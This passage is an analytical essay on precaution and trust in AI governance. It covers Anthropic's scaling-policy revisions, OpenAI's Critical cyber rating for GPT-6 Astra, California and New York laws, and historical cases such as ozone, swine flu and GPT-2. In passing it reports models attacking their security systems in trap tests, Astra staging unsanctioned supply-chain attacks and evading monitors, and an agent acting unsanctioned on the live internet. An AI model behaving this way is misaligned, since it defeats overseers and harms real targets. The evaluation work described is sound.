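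These beliefs affect what the field counts as a disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of its potential. On this definition, a billion years of peaceful and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, like nuclear extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also think the definition limits the remedies people propose. The philosopher Toby Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the century, but recommended research to make advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping it. Someone who does not see slow progress as a catastrophe has much less reason to rule out a delay.

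They also fear that warnings of extinction will justify emergency powers. Bostrom has discussed constant surveillance of everyone as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. They point out that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give one person the power to launch its nuclear weapons. They propose that researchers separate the study of how likely a catastrophe is from the ethics of what makes it bad, disclose their moral assumptions, and submit policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

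One reply is that academics may explore whatever ideas they like. Cremer and Kemp answer that the field already advises governments and has reached the UN. This seems right, and the field's influence has grown since. They concede that an unpopular moral view could still be correct, so their argument is about who should decide and does not refute utilitarianism.

A more damaging reply is that people can fear extinction without holding these unusual beliefs. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive now, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes. They agree with Cremer and Kemp that a democratic government should not impose heavy sacrifices on its citizens for the sake of the far future. Leaving out the far future means using a smaller loss L in the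 threshold calculation described earlier. This raises the probability at which an expensive measure becomes worthwhile, but with eight billion lives at stake, that probability may still be low.

Cremer and Kemp also claim that democratic groups make better judgements, partly on the basis of a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. But the members of Hong and Page's groups all share a goal and can recognise a better solution when one of them finds it. People who disagree about AI often have neither a shared goal nor a way to recognise a better answer. The result is a reason to include more kinds of expert in forecasting, but it does little to show that an assembly would settle a dispute about values correctly. The better argument for an assembly is that its members would have to live with the risk.

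Some of the criticism also fits the field less well than it did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Many people who worry about extinction now favour the restrictions that Cremer and Kemp accused the field of neglecting, although calling for public buy-in is not the same as consulting the public.

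### Asking the public about AI

Several organisations have tried to ask the public for its views. In early 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 randomly selected residents to spend three weekends discussing AI in Europe. They heard from experts, worked in small groups and gave their recommendations to policymakers. A group of 60 can reflect a country's mix of ages and backgrounds reasonably well, but it can't show exactly how strong the country's opinions are.

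Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses larger groups and measures opinion directly. In 2023 it ran a forum for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants took a survey, read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups by video, questioned experts and then took the survey again. By the end, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know what they are talking to. Repeating the survey lets researchers compare informed opinions with first reactions, which is not possible with a feedback form like the one in *GM Nation?*.

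The Stanford method corrects the worst fault of the British debate because participants do not select themselves. But Meta commissioned the forum, and its subject was how chatbots should behave, so anyone who thought that companies should not build more powerful AI at all had little opportunity to say so. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic gave participants more freedom in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements but didn't discuss them with each other, and the subject was again how one company's product should behave.

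Participation can also come too late to matter. Much of the EU's AI law depends on technical standards that specify what companies must do to comply. Amodio argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that writing these standards is a political process, because the standards determine which harms regulators can address, and that industry has too much influence over it. A citizens' panel that discussed the law but not the standards would miss many of the decisions.

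An assembly on catastrophic risk would face a harder task than any of these, because its members could not settle the probability that experts dispute. They could still say how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for faster medical progress, and who should bear the losses from a delay. Experts would need to give them the range of estimates and explain why the estimates differ, and people on both sides should approve the briefing material. The government would also have to say beforehand what it would do with the answer. Many participants in *GM Nation?* suspected that ministers would ignore them, and better sampling would not have removed that suspicion.

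## How AI companies and legislatures have justified precautions

AI companies adopted the first of the main American precautions against AI catastrophe under their own rules, and a few states later made parts of those rules compulsory. No citizens' assembly chose any of these precautions. An outsider can apply the test of a legible decision to all of them. Whether anyone outside the company checked also matters, because a company that writes the rule, runs the tests and announces the result can explain its decision clearly and still be wrong.

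### Safeguards against a danger nobody had established

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If one of its models reached a stated level of dangerous ability, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

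Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under these safeguards, called ASL-3, without knowing whether the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons information. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, so a thief would need longer to copy a file as large as a model and would be easier to catch.

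This was a good decision by the test of legibility, because an outsider could identify the company, the unresolved question about weapons, the published rule and the condition for reversal. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust ASL-3 if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. However, the announcement first describes the rule as requiring the safeguards in cases of doubt and later as allowing the company to be cautious, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic had a choice.

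Anthropic was also free to change the rule. Its public list of policy versions shows that it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release (Anthropic, 2026). The standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay from the day of the release, criticised the company and pointed out that such policies are voluntary. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, because a trusted employee who works for a foreign government is extremely hard to stop. But relaxing a standard just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's future standards.

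### The promise to pause

The policy also implied that Anthropic would stop developing a model if it could not make it safe enough. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of problems. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had lost interest in regulation, and one company could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

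Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or even a pause.

The earlier threshold calculation helps to explain why doubt was enough to justify ASL-3 but not a pause. Classifiers are a small burden, so a small probability of harm justifies them. A pause is a much larger burden, and r, the share of the risk it removes, is smaller if competitors carry on. Suppose six companies each contribute a sixth of the risk. A company that pauses alone removes at most a sixth of the risk, but if all six pause, they remove all of it, and each company bears only the burden of its own delay. For that company, the danger would have to be six times as probable to justify pausing alone as to justify pausing with the others.

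Anthropic's argument goes further because it expects that if it fell behind, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. r would then be negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify one company pausing alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument's weak point is its reliance on Anthropic's own judgment that it is more careful than its competitors.

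People disagree about how firm the original promise was. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every AI company's safety promises as worthless.

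Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. They still expect the change to make the release of dangerously risky models more likely, because a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will alarm people less than a pause would have. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. Version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint members of the company's board, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewers.

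Anthropic made the reversal clear by publishing what it had changed and why. Its new position on pausing is less clear. Version 3.1 explains that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but any company has that freedom, and nothing Anthropic does could violate the statement.

In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* says the statement's main charge is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86*. They ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to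 advance as fast as possible, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. People with such different views of the danger probably signed for different reasons, so their signatures are better evidence that Anthropic's conduct looks inconsistent with its warnings than that its models are dangerous.

Anthropic defends itself as it did in February, by arguing that if it stopped alone, others would take the lead. Its critics could accept this about a pause and still object that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it, an objection that nobody can settle by testing a model.

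In the July 2026 letter, which restricted nobody, more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the US government to support tools for pacing development as a way out of the same problem. The six-company example shows why people who help set the pace might want help controlling it. If companies could verify that their competitors had slowed down too, each could promise to pause if the others did, and the promise would be worth keeping. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* endorsed pacing through a mixture of joint action by companies and government intervention, but left the concrete proposals for later.

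### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, accept or reject the recommendation.

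The company first had to apply the Critical rule in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
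| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the activities that fell short of the new security requirements and continued smaller-scale training, which looks like less than a halt. But the rule allowed development once the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI may have believed it had done so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names the two dangers that the safeguards had to cover, misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get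 round its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. The announcement gives no minimum acceptable rate, so readers cannot tell why 91.5 percent is enough.

OpenAI's two-week pause followed an actual break-in and came before the company had raised the possibility of a Critical rating. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that it needs a broader approach than its current framework. The pause counts somewhat against the view that no company can slow down alone, because OpenAI did stop for a while, despite reporting great cost and delay. But a two-week pause doesn't show whether it could have stopped for a year.

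The outside check on the rating came later, on 1 December, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

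Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this network, because a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts. The results are weaker evidence about the "many" real systems in OpenAI's first condition, and fit the second condition better. Irregular, another outside evaluator, found more mixed results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for its predecessor, but that neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

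AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it tested how dangerous the models would be without them. OpenAI's decision to release the models depended on a different claim, that the safeguards work. A headline saying that government testers supported the company could easily suggest that they had approved the release. The results also appeared three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

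OpenAI and AISI reported different findings about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of its tests, which set traps for models facing very difficult tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. On 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be correct because the tests were different, but someone who read only OpenAI's results would have been too confident that Astra was an improvement in every respect. OpenAI did publish some unwelcome findings. Its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

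### From a veto to a law in California

California's SB 1047 would have gone further than either company's policy. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He asked for an approach based on evidence and objected that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones could turn out to be equally dangerous. Outsiders knew who had made the decision and why, but not how much evidence would have changed his mind.

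Newsom asked three experts to lead a study, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The study produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends a "trust but verify" approach. It acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe harm, but argues that California needs to govern it anyway. It also accepts a broader range of evidence than critics of the bill had, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harm that has already happened.

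Most of the proposals from Bommasani and colleagues would produce more evidence, as would the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. Companies would disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, and the law would protect employees who raise the alarm and outside researchers who test a company's models. Legislators can support these measures without deciding whether the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, which is probably why the proposals attracted less opposition than SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that a law state the purpose of its thresholds and allow officials to replace them, because a measure such as computing power may stop being a good indicator of danger.

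SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, turned much of this into law. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic volunteered such a justification in February, and the law now entitles outsiders to one. This right is limited because Anthropic addresses the legal requirements partly through a separate compliance document, and it can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without necessarily changing that document.

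Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law mostly makes companies' decisions easier to see, and relies on customers, journalists and later legislatures to object to bad ones.

### New York, Illinois and the White House

Three other measures add deadlines, fines and auditors. The first is New York's RAISE Act, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The second is an Illinois law, the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, described in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI,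 Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord.

| Measure | Status | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards |

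The outside audits that Newsom vetoed in 2024 returned within two years, in another state and under a president who opposes much AI regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) was unimpressed by the accord and summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

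According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, so it would have made more sense to agree on the standard first. The companies will also choose and presumably pay the auditors. Financial audits work in much the same way, and Arthur Andersen approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from Enron. The agreement would be more convincing if someone else picked the auditors and the public could read their reports.

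The federal government has also been less open about its own rules. In August 2026 it announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of advanced AI but did not release it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But outsiders who don't know the rules can't tell whether the government applied them fairly.

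### What thresholds, reasons, tests and whistleblowers add

A threshold set in advance commits a company before it knows which of its products will be affected. One threshold in Anthropic's old policy was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in the meantime, and it did, but a threshold is of limited use if the company can move it as a model approaches.

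When a company publishes its reasons for a decision, people can dispute the decision without guessing at motives, but they see only what the company chooses to disclose. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and it then extended the testing interval to six months. The lapse was trivial and the longer interval may well produce better tests, but outsiders knew about the lapse only because Anthropic reported it.

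Outside testing can contradict the company, as AISI's results on supply-chain attacks did. It can also be late, answer a different question from the one that matters, or even be dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs an AI agent "took autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet" and targeted real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident and tightened its security. An outside auditor with access to the most capable models will need security as good as the developer's.

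Whistleblower protection is the only one of these devices that can reveal what a company is hiding from its auditors. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on other laws. Whistleblowers also need something definite to report. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its scaling policy anonymously and has a policy against retaliation, but because it dropped the commitment to pause, staff can't report a failure to pause as a violation. Similarly, under SB 53, an employee can show that a company broke a precise safety framework much more easily than a vague one. Coxon attracted far more attention by resigning and going public than a confidential report would have, but a regulator can investigate a report.

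### Safer, or only more trusted?

Most of the evidence that these precautions improve safety is about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers. OpenAI's refusal figures are a real improvement, but they don't show that misuse has become difficult. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts against a model that refuses 91.5 percent of them, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including monitoring of suspicious accounts. However, the refusal rate measures only one of the company's defences, using a test the company chose.

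OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is encouraging about the safeguards, but it reflects less well on the company's decision to run the models internally with reduced safeguards at the time. As for the laws, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no Illinois audit will be available before 2028.

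There is even less evidence about trust. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. They expect careful policy to reassure the worried, but the survey did not test that. At the White House, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. An audit might build that confidence without making any model safer, creating the false sense of security that Newsom feared from SB 1047. The legal power to shut things down raised trust most in Slovic's experiment, and an auditor working under a voluntary accord lacks that power.

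Anthropic's February announcement was more honest about the limits of its promise than the old footnote had been, but this earned the company little trust. Some of the people who had followed the policy most closely trusted Anthropic less afterwards.

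## What happens to trust after a precaution is taken

Usually no disaster follows a precaution. Outsiders who could not check the warning beforehand cannot tell from this whether the precaution was necessary, because they should expect the same outcome whether the precaution worked or the warning was wrong.

The more effective a precaution is, the less people can learn from the absence of a disaster about whether the warning was right. Suppose a warning has a 50 percent chance of being right, and that if it is right, disaster is certain unless someone prevents it. If nobody acts and no disaster comes, the warning was wrong. If people take a precaution with a 20 percent chance of preventing the disaster, and none occurs, the chance that the warning was right falls to 17 percent. If the precaution is 90 percent effective, the chance falls only to 47 percent, and if it is perfect, the chance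 stays at 50 percent. To learn more, outsiders have to look at places that took no precaution or measure the suspected cause of the harm directly.

### Whether precautions reassure people

A precaution can affect trust as soon as it is announced. In the early 2000s, European governments considered precautions against radiation from mobile phones and masts, partly to calm the public. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) tested whether such measures calm people.

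In the first experiment, 246 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Innsbruck in Austria, read a short text about "electrosmog". Every version included an international commission's view that current exposure limits were adequate. Most versions added a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's limits, which were ten times stricter in some areas. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who did not, although the result for keeping exposure low was only marginally significant. Some versions also included scientists' doubts about whether the protection was sufficient, but this made no detectable difference.

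The second experiment, with 84 people, tested a precaution about how decisions are made. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. They had less trust than the others that public health was protected, but did not feel significantly more threatened.

Wiedemann and Schütz conclude that people take a precaution as a sign that the danger may be real. This is plausible, but none of the texts in their experiments described a precaution that protected the reader. Participants read about a recommendation, about what local communities or authorities wanted, or about stricter limits in another country. An Austrian who learned that Switzerland had stricter limits had some reason to feel less protected. The experiments may therefore show more about how people react to hearing that others want precautions than about how they react to receiving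 one.

Later results are mixed. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018) cites several more studies in which precautionary messages raised perceived risk. It also describes one in which brochures about the radiation tended to raise concern whether they mentioned precautions or only matters such as technical details, so drawing attention to the subject may have been enough to cause concern. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (2016) failed to replicate the original effect among 1,717 Australians.

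Part of the difficulty is that researchers usually ask people about their risk without specifying whether to assume the precaution is taken. *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* points out that people's sense of their risk from sexually transmitted disease depends on whether they use condoms. Likewise, someone who reports feeling threatened by phone radiation might be thinking of the risk with or without the precaution. A person could reasonably conclude from a precautionary message that the danger is greater than they had supposed and that the precaution reduces it. That response may disappoint a government that only wants to calm people, but a government that thinks the danger may be real has less reason to be disappointed.

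### How often a precaution proves needless

Critics of precaution often argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples by searching for published claims of over-regulation and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 alleged false alarms in health and environmental regulation, most of them from a handful of publications.

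They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. They relied on reviews by international bodies where these existed, then on national reviews, then on the scientific literature. Their list of cases divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
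| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the danger too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, judged without its waste |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

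However, four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautions prove needless, because the list is a sample of accusations and leaves out both sensible and pointless rules that nobody attacked. The figure also includes unsettled cases. Among the 32 cases where the evidence showed whether the suspected danger existed, 28 dangers were real and four, or one in eight, were false alarms.

The standard of proof makes it hard to show that a warning was a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A needless rule could therefore count as unsettled for decades. Hansen and Tickner counted genetically modified organisms as unsettled before the US National Academies published their favourable review of GM crops.

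A critic could also accept that a danger was real and still think the rule did more harm than good. Hansen and Tickner classify DDT as a real risk, but critics of restricting it usually complain that malaria spread. They exclude the MMR scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, yet vaccination rates in Britain fell. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

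Their count is probably too low, but the accusers were often badly wrong too. They called acid rain, global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer false alarms.

### Ozone: a warning that measurements supported

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to 1974. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases, common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed such ozone loss.

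After the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. Anyone judging the ban in 1984 would have had some reason to call it an overreaction. But in 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, which no model had predicted.

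Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990. Aircraft measurements from around the time of the signing linked the hole to chlorine. As the evidence grew stronger, governments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out.

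Nobody can observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, but scientists could measure each step of the predicted process. After CFC production fell, the concentration of CFCs in the air leveled off and then declined, and scientists later found signs that the Antarctic ozone hole was healing. A 2022 assessment backed by the United Nations projected that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level around 2066. The signs of healing are much better evidence that the treaty was needed than the mere absence of disaster, because a needless treaty would not have produced them.

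### Swine flu: a reasonable gamble that failed

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Some experts thought major flu epidemics came about every eleven years, so the next one was due, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing one. But blood tests suggested that about 200 young men had caught the virus, and most had only mild illness, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the head of a federal infectious-disease institute at the time.

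President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population at a cost of $135 million, and said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The threshold calculation makes this look reasonable. Hansen and Tickner report that the 1968 flu pandemic cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, it was worth its cost whenever the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 7 percent (135 ÷ 1,950), ignoring any harm from the vaccine.

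One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Supporters of immediate vaccination thought distributing it then would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. But according to the minutes, the advisory committee never properly discussed storage. Many scientists who later met Ford felt he had already decided.

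New evidence soon weakened the case for vaccinating everyone. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. The programme continued until December, by which time about 40 million people had received the vaccine. Health officials then suspended it over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people had developed it, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

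Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world in the winter of 1976–77, even in places without mass vaccination, so it was unusually clear that the vaccine had not prevented an epidemic. The press accused officials of incompetence, more than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and David Sencer, who had recommended the vaccination programme as director of the Center for Disease Control, lost his job.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for not preparing to reconsider their decision. Sencer maintained that officials had reassessed it, but they had not told the public in advance what evidence would stop the vaccinations. Sencer and Millar still defended the decision thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). Hansen and Tickner also think it was not obviously wrong given what scientists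 knew in March. Continuing to vaccinate was harder to justify by autumn, and people who call the whole programme an overreaction often fail to distinguish the decision to start from the decision to continue.

### GPT-2: a small precaution with a long afterlife

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version and released one about 8 percent of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company admitted that it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was "the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It promised to discuss the policy again in six months.

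OpenAI kept this promise. In May it released a larger version of GPT-2 and adopted a staged release, publishing bigger versions one at a time and watching for misuse. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and was still withholding the full model. Its research partners had found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said misuse of the latest version could change its plans.

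OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Readers rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the smaller version already available, so further delay would have achieved little. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

Some researchers thought OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 was wise, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted the day after the announcement, argued for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI was wrong. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought the staged release was not particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but saw some value in the precedent.

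People now tend to remember a stronger warning about GPT-2 than OpenAI gave. The Decoder puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the original announcement. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the researcher John Thickstun cited GPT-2 as a reason for doubt in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, and recalled that the risks had "seemed overblown".

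The critics were largely right about GPT-2 itself. The feared harms did not appear even after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model, so the delay cannot explain their absence. But OpenAI had also warned about language models in general, and in 2024 it reported that covert influence campaigns were using its later, much more capable models. GPT-2 is therefore a better example of a company worrying about a real danger several years too early than of a danger that never existed. The delay did modest harm by holding up research on one model.

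### Whether people stop listening

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) argues that technology companies have made so many failed predictions that the public no longer knows what to believe. The examples include Bill Gates's promise to eliminate spam and Elon Musk's prediction of a man on Mars. But other people's failed promises are weak evidence about the reliability of Coxon or Hubinger. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, so it could not have turned out to be a false alarm within a month.

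Psychologists have found a cry-wolf effect in the laboratory. In experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz told people to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it, and they showed less fear at the next warning. Evidence from real emergencies is less consistent. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents after two hurricanes had threatened South Carolina but struck further north. The earlier false alarms made little difference to whether people evacuated.

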